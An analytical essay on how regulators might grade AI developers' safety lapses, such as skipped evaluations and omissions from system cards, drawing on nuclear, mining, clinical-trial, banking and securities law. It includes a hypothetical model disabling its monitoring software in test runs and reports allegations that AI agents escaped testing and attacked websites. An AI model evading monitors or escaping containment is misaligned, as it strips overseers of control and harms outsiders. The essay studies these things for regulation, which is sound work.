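The NRC has had particular trouble drawing the line between minor and Green. Inspectors used to ask, for example, whether a deficiency could become a more significant safety concern if left uncorrected, and they answered inconsistently. The number of Green findings differed between regions, most of all in 2013. Guidance and training in 2015 narrowed the differences, but NRC staff still thought the questions were open to subjective interpretation and expected the effect of the training to fade as inspectors left.

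The agency's records are consistent with this. The number of green findings revealed by a problem with equipment or operations fell by 25% to 50% over about 20 years. The number that depended on an inspector noticing something fell much more sharply between 2015 and 2020, then rose again. The pandemic explains part of this swing, because it disrupted inspections. But NRC staff also noted that findings of this second kind depend more on how inspectors interpret the threshold.

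In May 2026 the NRC moved the "more than minor" question into the process that assigns colours to findings, with criteria meant to be more objective. The law firm Morgan Lewis notes in *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) that the change doesn't affect how findings above Green are graded. The new screen drew a formal objection from within the NRC's staff, and the agency has not made the objection public.

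A further change in August 2026 is closer to the problem of a skipped AI evaluation, because it concerns plants that can't measure their workers' radiation doses. Like a developer that has skipped an evaluation, such a plant doesn't know how large the danger is. When grading failures in protecting workers from radiation, the NRC had treated a "compromised ability to assess dose" as a reason to put a finding above Green. NRC's *Change Notice 26-035* (2026) makes it only a sign that the deficiency is more than minor, which is enough for a finding but not, by itself, for a serious one.

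The NRC can also stop investigating when it is unclear whether the operator broke any rule, as long as the issue could be no worse than Green and resolving it would take too much effort. This is reasonable when analysts can establish the maximum risk. The wording of OpenAI's framework was also arguably unclear in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, but a regulator would have had no comparable way to show that missing safeguards could add little risk.

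The NRC aims to decide the final grade of a finding that may be above Green within 255 days of identifying it, and an AI developer could replace its model more than once in that time. The NRC handles false information and failures to report through a separate enforcement process, because they interfere with oversight even if they add no risk.

### What makes a mining violation serious

US mine inspectors grade violations without calculating how often they cause harm. Under federal law, a violation is "significant and substantial" if it could significantly and substantially contribute to a safety or health hazard. Other violations can still lead to a fine, but this label exposes a mine to heavier sanctions if violations continue.

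The Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission, which decides disputes between mine operators and the government, set out the test in *Mathies Coal* (1984). The government has to show:

1. a violation of a mandatory safety standard;
2. a distinct safety hazard to which the violation contributed;
3. a reasonable likelihood that the hazard would result in an injury;
4. a reasonable likelihood that the injury would be reasonably serious.

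Judges disagreed about which element of the test covered the likelihood of the hazard itself. The commission moved that question into the second element in *Newtown Energy* (2016) and restated the test in *Peabody Midwest Mining* (2020). The government must now show that the violation was reasonably likely to cause the hazard that the standard exists to prevent, and then that the hazard, if it occurred, would be reasonably likely to injure someone. The first and last elements are essentially unchanged.

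If a conveyor belt was missing a guard, a judge would consider how likely a miner was to touch the moving belt, whether touching it would probably cause an injury, and how bad that injury would be. The judge assumes that mining would have continued normally, so the inspector who found the guard missing doesn't have to prove that someone was about to be injured.

This test works well for accidents that happen fairly often, but it could excuse almost any failure to prepare for a rare disaster. In *Cumberland Coal Resources* (2013), a federal appeals court considered a case about badly placed lifelines, the ropes that guide miners out of a smoke-filled tunnel. The company argued that an emergency was unlikely. The court upheld the commission's view that judges should assume the emergency has happened, because lifelines are used only in emergencies.

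AI safeguards against catastrophic misuse matter only if someone attempts the misuse. A regulator that required proof that an attempt was likely would therefore rarely judge a missing safeguard to be serious.

### Unreliable data in clinical trials

The European rules for clinical trials treat damage to evidence as a kind of harm. Article 52 of Regulation 536/2014 requires a trial's sponsor (the company or institution responsible for the trial) to notify the member states concerned within seven days of learning of a serious breach. A breach of the regulation or of the trial's protocol is serious if it is "likely to affect to a significant degree" a participant's safety and rights or the reliability and robustness of the trial's data.

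A sponsor may therefore have to report a breach that injured nobody. Suppose a hospital stores blood samples at the wrong temperature, so they can't be used to check whether a drug damages the liver. The participants are no worse off, but a regulator might later approve a drug that damages the liver, putting patients outside the trial at risk. If the hospital spoiled only three of several thousand samples, the breach would probably not be serious, because researchers could still check for liver damage using the rest.

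Like a drug trial, a dangerous-capability evaluation produces data that other people rely on to decide whether a product is safe. But regulators review a drug trial's protocol in advance and its participants agree to take part, whereas an AI developer writes its own evaluation plan and most of the people at risk have never heard of it. Both differences seem to be reasons for an AI regulator to be stricter than a drug regulator about unreliable data.

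### Bank regulators move away from process

US bank regulators have gone in the opposite direction. In October 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) proposed to reserve most formal criticism for practices that threaten a bank's finances. They adopted the proposal with some changes in a final rule published in the Federal Register (2026) on 1 September 2026 and effective from 2 November. The Federal Reserve did not join them but has adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026).

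Under the rule, regulators can call a bank's practice "unsafe or unsound", which is a ground for orders and fines, only if it departs from generally accepted standards of prudent operation and meets a harm requirement. The practice must either have already materially harmed the bank's financial condition or be likely, if it continues, to do so or to create a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund.

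Examiners can issue a "matter requiring attention", a criticism that the bank has to act on, under a lower standard. The practice must still be imprudent, but the same harm need only be reasonably expected under current or reasonably foreseeable conditions. Examiners can also issue one for a violation of banking law, but they intend to do so only for "substantive" violations, such as repeated ones or those with more than a minimal effect on customers or on the accuracy of the bank's records.

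Examiners can tell the bank to fix lesser violations. They record other weaknesses as "supervisory observations", which the bank is free to ignore. Examiners can't turn an observation into a formal criticism just because the bank has ignored it year after year.

Some commenters wanted "likely" to mean at least 51%. Others replied that nobody could credibly put a number on such predictions. The regulators refused to set a percentage, a dollar amount or a time limit, because they thought requiring numbers would give "a false sense of precision".

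Supporters argued that a high percentage of examiners' criticisms concerned non-financial risks and that responding to them took up more and more of bank employees' time. With fewer criticisms, they said, banks could concentrate on the important ones. The OCC expects the banks it supervises to save more than $100 million a year. The American Action Forum's *Bank Supervision* predicts less overreach by examiners but warns that success will depend on implementation.

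Critics replied that once material harm is likely, it is often too late to prevent it. They also objected that "likely" leaves out improbable risks with severe consequences, and that weak policies and procedures can be early signs of financial trouble. The regulators answered that these commenters had not demonstrated a link between weak procedures and financial trouble, and that such a link didn't match the regulators' own experience. But the OCC acknowledged that the narrower standard could delay the discovery of risks, though it called this unlikely.

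Both sides can cite Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023 after rising interest rates cut the value of its bonds and depositors rushed to withdraw their money. The Federal Register notice presents that month's bank failures as evidence that regulators should concentrate on material financial risks. The agencies also argue that the new standard would have let examiners act in time, because in 2022 they could have considered a large rise in interest rates reasonably foreseeable.

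The Federal Reserve, which supervised the bank, reported in its own review in April 2023 that the bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks. Many concerned governance and risk management, so examiners had noticed weak processes at a bank that was in real danger. The bank still failed, partly because supervisors were slow to make it fix the problems. This supports the claim that a long list of criticisms can hide the urgent ones. It is a weaker argument for making fewer criticisms, since the supervisors could have ranked the 31 findings and insisted that the bank fix the most important. A single case also can't show how well process warnings predict failure, because many banks receive them and survive.

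The regulators had planned to apply the new definition to individual bankers as well, but dropped the idea because an employee could cause a sizeable loss without materially harming a very large bank, and then repeat the misconduct at a smaller one. An AI regulator that measured harm against the developer's size would similarly overlook serious harm caused by a very large developer, so it should measure harm to the public.

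### One skipped evaluation under each test

Suppose the developer in the earlier example skips its biological-weapons evaluation instead of running it late, and releases the model with ordinary safeguards. An auditor notices 60 days later. The developer's previous model had scored well below the level at which the framework requires stronger safeguards, and there is no sign that anyone has misused the new one.

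An inspector using the nuclear test would quickly find a performance deficiency, since the developer broke its own standard and could easily have avoided it. The deficiency is probably more than minor, by analogy with the lost ability to measure radiation doses. The colour of the finding depends on what the model could do. If the developer runs the evaluation now and the score is very low, the model didn't need stronger safeguards and the lapse added almost no risk, so the finding is Green. If the score is above the threshold, the public had access to an under-protected model for 60 days, and the finding could be well above Green.

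Under the mining test, the hazard is a model that can help someone make a biological weapon and lacks the safeguards for it. Because the previous model scored low, the government would struggle to show that skipping the evaluation was reasonably likely to cause this hazard. If the previous model had scored high, that would be much easier to show, but the government would still have to show that someone was reasonably likely to use the model to hurt people. If a judge assumed that someone would attempt an attack, as judges assume a fire in the lifeline cases, a high score would probably be enough, but a low score would not, because the model couldn't have helped the attacker much.

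The lapse is probably a serious breach under the clinical-trial test, whatever the later score, because the company approved the release without the data its framework required. Data it collects 60 days later can't have informed that approval. The company could argue that the missing data was insignificant if another good test of the final version covered the same danger.

To apply the banking test, the regulator has to consider public safety instead of a bank's financial condition. Skipping the evaluation was imprudent, but doing so once probably wasn't likely to cause material harm if the developer had a good record. The lower threshold is easier to meet because examiners consider what would happen if the practice continued. A company that keeps releasing more capable models without testing them could reasonably be expected to release a dangerous one. If the lapse was an isolated mistake,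 the regulator might only tell the company to run the evaluation.

| Test | Score not yet known | Later score very low | Later score above threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | More than minor; no colour yet | Green | Possibly well above Green |
| Mining, ordinary test | Probably not significant and substantial | Not significant and substantial | Doubtful, since misuse must be reasonably likely |
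| Mining, attempt assumed | Unclear | Not significant and substantial | Probably significant and substantial |
| Clinical trials | Serious breach | Probably still a serious breach | Serious breach |
| Banking, unsafe or unsound | Probably not | No | Arguable |
| Banking, matter requiring attention | Arguable if the practice may continue | Probably not if isolated | Probably yes |

The tests differ most in the first column, which shows the regulator's position on the day it learns of the lapse. If the regulator has to show that harm was likely, the developer benefits from having no test result, but under the clinical-trial test the missing result is itself the reason to report the breach.

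That test would also catch many lapses that turn out to be harmless. This is acceptable because a company that commits a serious breach must at first only report it within seven days, which is a small burden compared with a fine. An AI regulator could use a similar rule to decide which lapses developers must report and whether they must rerun a test. It could then wait for better evidence about the added risk before choosing a penalty.

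### Grading risk without a risk model

The main objection to using harm tests for AI is that no accepted model exists for calculating how much risk a lapse added. Engineers can calculate this for a reactor because they know how its parts depend on one another and have decades of records on how often pumps and valves fail. To calculate it for the skipped biological evaluation, an analyst would need to know how many people want to make a biological weapon, how many would turn to this model, how much it would help them, and how often they would then succeed.

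If experts' estimates of three of these quantities each vary by a factor of ten, the answer can vary by a factor of a thousand. The bottom of the NRC's Red band is only a hundred times the top of its Green band, so the same lapse could be rated Green or Red depending on which expert the regulator asked.

This argument is convincing against copying the NRC's numbers but less so against harm tests in general, because the mining, clinical-trial and banking tests work without such numbers. A regulator can also compare two lapses without knowing the absolute risk of either. For example, skipping an evaluation is almost certainly worse if the developer offers the model to the public for 60 days than if it offers the same model to 50 employees for six days.

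One way to make such comparisons systematically is an ordinal scale, which ranks lapses without claiming to measure the distance between them. For a skipped evaluation, the levels might be:

- Level 1: another good test of the released version covered the same danger, and the score was low.
- Level 2: no other test covered the danger, but the model already had the safeguards that the framework requires for a dangerous model.
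- Level 3: the model had only ordinary safeguards, but earlier evidence suggested that it was far below the threshold.
- Level 4: the model had only ordinary safeguards, and earlier evidence suggested that it was near or above the threshold.

The hypothetical lapse is at level 3, because the previous model scored well below the threshold. It would move to level 4 if the developer had good reason to expect a large jump in ability. A reviewer could assign a level on the first day and revise it once a score is available.

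The NRC's trouble with the "more than minor" screen suggests that reviewers may interpret "far below" differently, and that a single round of training may not fix this for long. Before using a scale, a regulator could give the same case files to several reviewers and rewrite any level on which they often disagree. It should also avoid adding levels together, since the scale doesn't imply that two lapses at level 2 are as bad as one at level 4.

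Nuclear security offers another model for grading lapses. The NRC's *Security Significance Determination Process for Power Reactors* (2026) covers deficiencies in a plant's protection against a "design basis threat", the kind of attack the plant must be able to defeat. An AI regulator could similarly define a reference attacker. OpenAI's framework comes close, because one of its thresholds refers to a novice with basic technical training. The regulator would then ask whether the lapse gave such a person a better chance of success, and would not need to estimate how many such people exist. However, a developer might prepare only for the attacker in the definition.

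Safety frameworks also contain tiers that a regulator could borrow. OpenAI, for example, distinguishes "High" capability from a more dangerous "Critical" level. A regulator could treat a missed test for a higher tier as more serious, and become stricter as a developer's models become more capable. US bank regulators similarly lower the threshold for material harm as a bank becomes riskier and more complex.

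The weakness of this approach is that developers define the tiers. A company that sets a higher threshold for its "High" tier would be found to have fewer serious lapses than a cautious competitor whose model is equally dangerous, so relying on companies' tiers would give them another reason to promise less. Tiers may also differ between companies. A regulator could limit both problems by publishing its own scale for the dangers listed in the statute and deciding where each company's tiers fall on it. That would take technical staff, which a state attorney general's office may not have.

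Safety cases would give a regulator more detail about a particular lapse. A safety case sets out the developer's argument that a model is safe enough, so a reviewer can remove the missing evaluation and see how much of the argument is left. Suppose the developer skipped a biological evaluation, and its safety case claimed both that the model couldn't help a novice make a weapon and that its filters would block any attempt. If separate tests support the claim about the filters, the argument is weaker but still stands. If the developer instead used only ordinary safeguards because it believed the model was harmless, very little of the argument is left.

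This method doesn't require an estimate of how many people might misuse the model, but it works only if the parts of the argument are independent. For example, if tests of the model and of its filters use the same list of dangerous questions, a gap in the list weakens both claims. A reviewer also can't tell from a safety case how much harm would follow if the argument failed, so the regulator still needs a scale for severity.

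A developer could also rewrite its safety case after a lapse to make the missing evaluation look unimportant. The reviewer should therefore use the version the company's executives had when they approved the release. If the company had none then, the regulator could reasonably assume that the decision depended on the missing evaluation until the company produces pre-release records showing otherwise.

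## Testing whether the missing or false information mattered

A developer can make a sensible decision about a model and still mislead people outside the company. Suppose the safety staff saw a worrying score, discussed it properly and released the model with suitable safeguards, but someone left the score out of the system card. A regulator using the prejudice test would conclude that the omission didn't change the company's decision, and one using the harm test would probably find little added danger. But the lapse can still be serious under the information test, because the regulator asks whether the score would have mattered to a reasonable person relying on the card.

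This test suits lapses in documentation and reporting. Most of the law behind it comes from American disputes over what companies told their investors. Investors, like readers of a system card, rely on a description written by a company that knows far more than they do and has reasons to sound reassuring.

### How important a fact has to be

In 1969 National Industries bought 34% of TSC Industries from the founder's family and put five of its nominees on TSC's ten-member board. The board then proposed selling TSC's assets to National. Northway, a shareholder, sued, partly because the document sent to shareholders before the vote didn't mention that National's president chaired TSC's board.

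In that case, *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court held that an omitted fact is material if there is "a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important" in deciding how to vote. In other words, a reasonable investor would have thought the missing fact significantly altered the "total mix" of information available. The fact about the chairman did not clearly meet this standard, because shareholders already knew about the 34% stake and the five directors.

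A shareholder doesn't have to prove that anyone would have voted differently, which makes this test easier to satisfy than the prejudice test. But the Court rejected the lower court's standard, under which a fact was material if a shareholder "might" consider it important. It worried that companies afraid of being sued would bury shareholders in trivial information. Some system cards are already more than a hundred pages long, and a regulator that treated every omission as material could lead developers to add trivial details that make them harder to use.

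Uncertain facts need a further test, which the Court set out in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988). Basic, a manufacturer, publicly denied three times that it was in merger talks, although it had been talking to Combustion Engineering. People who had sold their shares between the first denial and the announcement of the merger sued because they had missed the higher price. Basic argued that merger talks become material only once the companies have agreed on the price and structure of the deal.

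The Court rejected that cutoff and held that the importance of an uncertain event depends on both its probability and its magnitude, so an unlikely event can be material if it would be big enough. It suggested looking at what the company's leaders did, such as passing board resolutions or instructing investment bankers. A regulator can look for similar signs at an AI developer. For example, if executives held two urgent meetings about a test result, it will be hard for them to argue later that the result wouldn't have mattered to anyone outside the company.

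The Court in *Basic* also separated the importance of a fact from the reasons for keeping it secret. A company may have a good reason not to discuss a merger, and it can decline to comment, but that reason doesn't make a false denial harmless. Similarly, an AI developer might reasonably withhold the questions in a biological-weapons test because they could help an attacker. It can say that it is withholding them, but it shouldn't describe the results in a way that suggests there was nothing to withhold.

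### Why a percentage cannot settle the question

Accountants have long used a rule of thumb that an error of less than 5% in a company's accounts is immaterial. In *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) accepted the rule as a first step but warned companies and auditors not to rely on it alone. A small error can still matter if it turns a loss into a profit, hides a change in a trend or a failure to meet analysts' expectations, affects compliance with a regulation, or increases managers' pay.

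Most of these have a fairly close equivalent in a system card. An error of two percentage points in a score is more serious if it moves the score across a capability threshold, if it hides that each new model has scored much higher than the last, or if an executive's bonus depends on the release date.

The SEC's staff explained in the bulletin that an intention to mislead doesn't make an error material, but can be strong evidence that it is, since managers rarely disguise something they think nobody will notice. They also told companies to consider errors both separately and together, and not to excuse a serious error because another offsets it. By the same reasoning, a developer that omitted one alarming result could not defend itself by pointing out that it had overstated the danger elsewhere in the card.

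Matrixx Initiatives, a drug company, argued for a different kind of cut-off, based on statistical significance. Its cold remedy Zicam accounted for about 70% of its sales. Medical professionals had told the company about more than ten patients who lost their sense of smell after using Zicam, but Matrixx kept predicting strong growth and publicly dismissed the suggestion that Zicam was the cause. When investors sued, Matrixx argued that the reports could not be material because there were too few to show a statistically significant risk.

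In *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), the Supreme Court unanimously held that investors may reasonably care about reports of harm from a drug even if the reports aren't statistically significant, since doctors and drug regulators often act on such evidence. The Court didn't require companies to disclose every complaint. It told judges to consider the source, content and context of the reports, which in this case were credible and threatened the company's main product.

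The same argument will come up in AI. Suppose a new model appears to disable its monitoring software in 2 of 400 test runs, and the previous model never did in 400. Chance could easily produce a difference that small, so a developer might leave it out of the card as noise. But most readers would want to know about the two runs if the transcripts show that the model found the monitor, worked out its purpose and switched it off. The runs probably don't matter if the monitor crashed for an unrelated reason.

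### Half-truths, and what the government did when it knew

Saying nothing is usually safer for a company than saying something incomplete. The Court said in *Basic* that silence is not misleading unless the company has a duty to speak. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), it confirmed that the SEC's main anti-fraud rule covers half-truths but not pure omissions. It gave the example of a child who has eaten a whole cake. Not mentioning it is a pure omission, while admitting only to having had dessert is a half-truth.

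A developer's choice of words can therefore decide a case. "We tested the model for dangerous capabilities and found no cause for concern" implies that the company has reported the important results, so leaving one out could make the sentence a half-truth. A company that published no card would not have told a half-truth, but it would have broken any duty to publish a card. A regulator that relied only on the information test would treat this company more leniently than one that disclosed most of its results. The regulator can avoid this by separately enforcing the duty to publish.

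*Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016) is the best-known modern case on half-truths told to the government. Yarushka Rivera, a teenager, died after a bad reaction to a drug prescribed at a Massachusetts mental-health clinic. Her parents later learned that few of the people who treated her were properly licensed. The clinic had billed Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, for her treatment without revealing this. Her parents sued under the False Claims Act, which penalises false claims for government money.

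The Supreme Court held that such a bill can be a misleading half-truth, but it called the materiality standard "demanding". Non-compliance that is "minor or insubstantial" isn't material. Nor is non-compliance material just because the government labelled the requirement a condition of payment or could have refused to pay. By the same reasoning, a framework that describes all of a developer's evaluations as "required" doesn't make each missing result material.

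The Court put a lot of weight on what the government does in practice. If the government pays a claim in full while actually knowing that the supplier broke a requirement, that is very strong evidence that the requirement isn't material. If the supplier knows that the government routinely refuses to pay in such cases, that suggests the requirement is material. When Rivera's case returned to the appeals court, the judges found that the licensing failures, as the parents had described them, were material. They saw no evidence that the state had paid the clinic while knowing about the failures.

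*Escobar* applies directly to a developer that sells a model to a federal agency and falsely implies in its invoices that it has met the contract's safety requirements. It is harder to apply to a state attorney general reading a system card. A paying agency makes the same kind of decision thousands of times, so a court can infer from its past decisions what it cares about. An attorney general who ignores a missing evaluation may have had no one available to look at it. AI regulators also have almost no enforcement record for a court to consult.

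Even so, a regulator should expect developers to cite its past inaction. If it learns of a lapse and decides not to pursue it, a short letter explaining why would help. Citing limited resources, for example, leaves the regulator freer to act later than saying nothing.

### Who the reasonable reader is

Securities disclosures have a fairly clear reader, an investor who wants to make money. A system card has several kinds of reader with different needs. A regulator may be deciding whether to open an inquiry, while a customer may be deciding whether to buy the model and what to let it do. An outside researcher wants to check the developer's claims or compare models. A member of the public might use the card to decide whether to trust the product, but most people will never read it.

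The table gives a rough judgement of how three omissions would look to each of them.

| Omitted fact | Regulator | Business customer | Outside researcher | Member of the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A biological-weapons score just below the threshold | Important | Possibly, if later restrictions would disrupt its business | Important | Important, because the risk falls on everyone |
| The model obeyed malicious instructions hidden in web pages in 8% of tests | Less important, unless this could lead to a catastrophe | Important if the model will browse the web | Important | Important to people who let it act for them |
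| How many attempts the model had at each task | Important if the regulator has technical staff | Probably not | Important | Probably not |

A developer could leave out the number of attempts a model was given without much consequence if the reader is a customer. A researcher would object, because a model that fails on its first attempt might succeed on its twentieth, so nobody can interpret the score without that number.

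In consumer cases, California courts already consider the audience when deciding whose reading of a message counts. In *Lavie v. Procter & Gamble* (2003), an appeals court judged painkiller advertisements by their effect on a reasonable consumer, who need not be suspicious or unusually alert but isn't the least sophisticated person either. The standard changes if a company aims its message at a particularly vulnerable group.

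For AI documents, the purpose of the duty is probably the best guide to which reader to consider. Developers send incident reports to a state office so that officials can respond, which makes the reader an official deciding whether to investigate or warn somebody. Developers have to publish their system cards, which suggests that lawmakers wanted outsiders of all kinds to be able to use them. A regulator could treat an omission from a card as material if it would have mattered to a reasonable member of any of the main groups of outsiders.

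This rule could bring back the flood of trivial detail that the Supreme Court feared, because researchers may care about almost everything. A developer can limit this problem by putting technical details in an appendix, where they won't get in a customer's way. But it should not be able to correct a misleading summary on page 2 with a footnote on page 190, because a customer may reasonably read no further than the summary.

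A regulator also has good reason to consider researchers even when its aim is to protect the public, because people who have never opened a system card rely on the assumption that somebody competent has checked it. The Supreme Court accepted a similar kind of reliance in *Basic*. It allowed investors to sue without proving that they had read the false denials, since they had relied on a market price that reflects what better-informed traders know. The comparison is imperfect because AI safety has no market price that falls when bad news comes out, and in securities cases that fall is often the best evidence that a fact mattered.

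A regulator could get comparable evidence from an experiment in which half of a group of corporate buyers read the card as published and the other half read a version that includes the missing result. Both halves would then say what they would let the model do. If their answers are almost the same, the omission probably didn't matter to buyers, though the result might be different with researchers. The experiment would cost too much for a minor lapse, but far less than a lawsuit.

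### One missing result out of twelve

Suppose a developer runs twelve dangerous-capability evaluations, each with 200 tasks. Its framework requires stronger safeguards if a model solves at least 50% of the tasks in any evaluation. The developer releases the model with ordinary safeguards and publishes a model card that lists eleven results, the highest being 22%. It writes in the card that the model "remained below the threshold in every evaluation".

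In the first version of the example, the missing evaluation is a chemistry test on which the model scored 12%. The card includes two other chemistry tests with similar scores. The missing result would barely change a reader's view of the model, so the omission is probably immaterial. The developer should still correct the card and may have broken its duty to publish a summary of each required assessment.

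A few facts could change this conclusion. If the missing test were the only one covering chemical weapons, a researcher would want to know that the developer had examined the danger at all. If the previous model had scored 1%, the jump to 12% might be the most interesting result in the card. And if the developer had left the result out because it had tested the wrong version of the model, the omission would conceal another lapse.

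In the second version, the missing result is a score of 47% on a biological-weapons test, and the eleven published scores stay the same. The sentence in the card is still literally true, but a reader would infer that the model is at least 28 percentage points below the threshold, when on one test it is only 3 points below.

The uncertainty in the score makes this worse. If every underlying success rate was equally plausible before the test, and the tasks are independent, a score of 94 out of 200 leaves about a 20% chance that the model's true rate is 50% or higher. With a score of 12%, that chance is almost zero. Under the approach in *Basic*, a 20% chance that the model is over the threshold deserves a lot of weight if such a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, and less if the test measures how well the model writes spam.

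The test didn't show that the model was over the threshold, and the developer might say so in its defense. After *Matrixx*, though, that lack of proof doesn't settle whether the evidence would have mattered to a reader. A regulator who saw 47% could have asked for another run, and a researcher could have tried better elicitation. The regulator doesn't have to prove that either would have done so.

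| | Omitted score of 12% | Omitted score of 47% |
|---|---|---|
| Share of evaluations missing | 1 in 12, or 8.3% | 1 in 12, or 8.3% |
| Developer's sentence literally true | Yes | Yes |
| Distance from the threshold that a reader would infer | At least 28 points | At least 28 points |
| Actual smallest distance | 28 points | 3 points |
| Chance that the true rate on the missing test is 50% or higher | Almost zero | About 20% |
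| Likely answer | Immaterial | Material |

The first row shows why counting omissions is a poor method. Both cards omit the same share of the results, and that share exceeds 5%. If the developer had run 40 evaluations, the missing biological test would be only 2.5% of the total, but the model would be just as dangerous.

Whether the 47% score mattered could also depend on what else readers knew. Suppose the developer had written in the card that it was treating the model as over the biological threshold and had added the stronger safeguards. Readers would then already have assumed the model was over the threshold, and the exact score would add much less. If an outside evaluator had published the 47% result, researchers would probably have found it, but a customer who read only the card would not.

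### California's case against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta's lawsuit of 16 November 2026 against OpenAI is partly about what the company told the public. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reported that no court had yet ruled on the allegations in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. Bonta repeated his accusations in a newsletter later that week, but The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) mentions no new filing.

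The suit makes two claims. The first is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The second is that OpenAI's unsafe testing is a public nuisance, which means it interferes with rights shared by a community or a considerable number of people. The information test is relevant mainly to the first claim. The nuisance claim is closer to the harm test, because the state argues that the potential harm from the testing outweighs its social value.

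Neither claim is brought under SB 53, and the complaint's caption cites only the Unfair Competition Law and a public-nuisance section of the Civil Code. In principle, a breach of SB 53 could support the Unfair Competition Law claim, because California courts let plaintiffs treat a violation of another law as an "unlawful" practice. The Unfair Competition Law also has some advantages for the state. SB 53 bans only materially false or misleading statements and excuses reasonable ones made in good faith. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state generally has to show that the public was likely to be deceived, but doesn't need to prove that the company intended to deceive.

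Bonta contrasts the warning signs that OpenAI allegedly ignored or missed with its public assurances that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. According to the complaint, OpenAI itself said it discovered that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) also reports the allegation that OpenAI failed to set up the continuous monitoring that its own Preparedness Framework called for.

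OpenAI could argue that some of its assurances were too vague for anyone to rely on. American courts often accept this defence for phrases such as "committed to excellence". It would work better for "robust safeguards" than for a claim of constant oversight, which the company's monitoring logs could prove or disprove. This again favours developers that make vague statements.

The most concrete allegation about disclosure is that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to state investigators but had made only 27 of them public, as Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports. If so, the public didn't know about more than 50 of them.

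Whether that gap is material depends on what the other incidents were. If they were brief escapes similar to the 27 OpenAI had described, a reader might learn little from hearing about them. If they included attacks on outsiders, or showed that escapes were becoming more frequent, they would probably alter the total mix. OpenAI's wording also matters, because "we have found 27 incidents" suggests a complete list and "here are 27 incidents" may not. The dates matter too, because OpenAI was reviewing its models' activity more broadly and may have found some incidents after it published.

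A court would need a dated list of all the incidents to answer these questions. Bonta alleges that OpenAI refused to give him one and responded to his subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office.

As IBTimes UK points out, OpenAI reported more than 80 losses of control, which is not the same as 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Attorney General Bonta called the attack on Hugging Face "only one of 80 known incidents", which a casual reader could easily take to mean 80 similar attacks.

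A smaller example shows that whether a statement misleads can depend on who reads it. Xinhua reports that OpenAI said the July incident did not affect customer data, while Hugging Face said the intruders accessed five customer datasets. Both statements can be true if OpenAI meant its own customers. An OpenAI customer would then have understood the company's statement correctly, but a Hugging Face customer who read only that statement might have been wrongly reassured.

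According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI objected that the suit singles it out for an industry-wide problem. The company also said it had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying misaligned behaviour.

These are reasonable points about the penalty and about whether the state should also investigate other companies. They don't answer the claim that OpenAI misled people, because other companies' problems don't make OpenAI's statement about its own oversight true. OpenAI might argue instead that its customers already knew that developers struggle to contain their agents, so further incidents would have told them little. But OpenAI called the July attack "unprecedented", which makes it hard to argue that readers had expected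 anything like it. The later reports can't correct what people believed before July, though they matter for judging what the public knew afterwards.

The state is asking the court to make OpenAI change its practices and surrender profits, and to impose civil penalties of $2,500 per violation on each of the two named defendants, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court counted each of 53 undisclosed incidents as one violation and held both defendants liable for all of them, the penalties would total $265,000, about a quarter of the maximum for a single violation of SB 53.

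Courts can also count the misleading communications, which produces far larger totals. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The penalty was only $1,250 per violation, but the company had distributed a very large number of brochures and other materials. One misleading sentence on a website could likewise be one violation or many thousands, depending on whether the court counts the sentence or its readers.

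## Measuring prejudice when the harm is spread thinly

A developer that skips a biological-weapons evaluation may slightly raise the risk of an attack for millions of people. This is diffuse harm, meaning harm or risk that is spread over so many people, or is so delayed or improbable, that no identified victim can show a loss. A regulator that looks for someone who was disadvantaged by the lapse will find nobody, even if the total danger was large.

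Courts often face this problem in lawsuits over personal data, where one mistake can affect millions of people very slightly. They generally refuse to award compensation just because a rule was broken. A regulator can learn from their reasoning without reaching the same result, because it usually isn't seeking compensation.

### Five obstacles

In the earlier example, a developer released a model without running its biological-weapons evaluation, and an auditor noticed 60 days later. Five things make it hard to measure what that lapse did:

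- There is no identified victim. An attack could hit any city, so everyone bears a small share of the added risk.
- The harm is improbable but could be enormous. Most likely nothing will happen, so a court that asks what probably happened will put the harm at zero.
- The harm may come late. Someone who learned from the model in June might not attempt an attack for two years, long after the regulator has to decide.
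- Other causes may contribute. An attacker might also use textbooks, another company's model and a supplier that never checks its customers.
- The lapse destroys evidence of its own effect. The skipped evaluation would have been the best record of what the model could do on the day of its release.

These obstacles have different solutions. A public authority can act for everyone when there is no identifiable victim, but this doesn't supply a missing test result. Multiplying a small probability by a large loss helps with improbable disasters, but it doesn't settle how much of a loss to attribute to one company out of several. A regulator should work out which obstacles it faces before concluding that the harm can't be measured.

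### Why American courts turn away people who were only at risk

A plaintiff in a US federal court needs standing, which requires a concrete injury. In *Spokeo, Inc. v. Robins* (2016), Thomas Robins claimed that a people-search website had published false details about him in breach of the Fair Credit Reporting Act. The US Supreme Court accepted that Congress had adopted the act's procedures to reduce the risk of false information, but held that Robins could not sue over a "bare procedural violation". A wrong postcode, for example, would rarely hurt anyone. According to Justia's summary of the case, the Court also accepted that violating a procedural right can sometimes be injury enough. It sent the case back, and the appeals court later decided that Robins did have standing.

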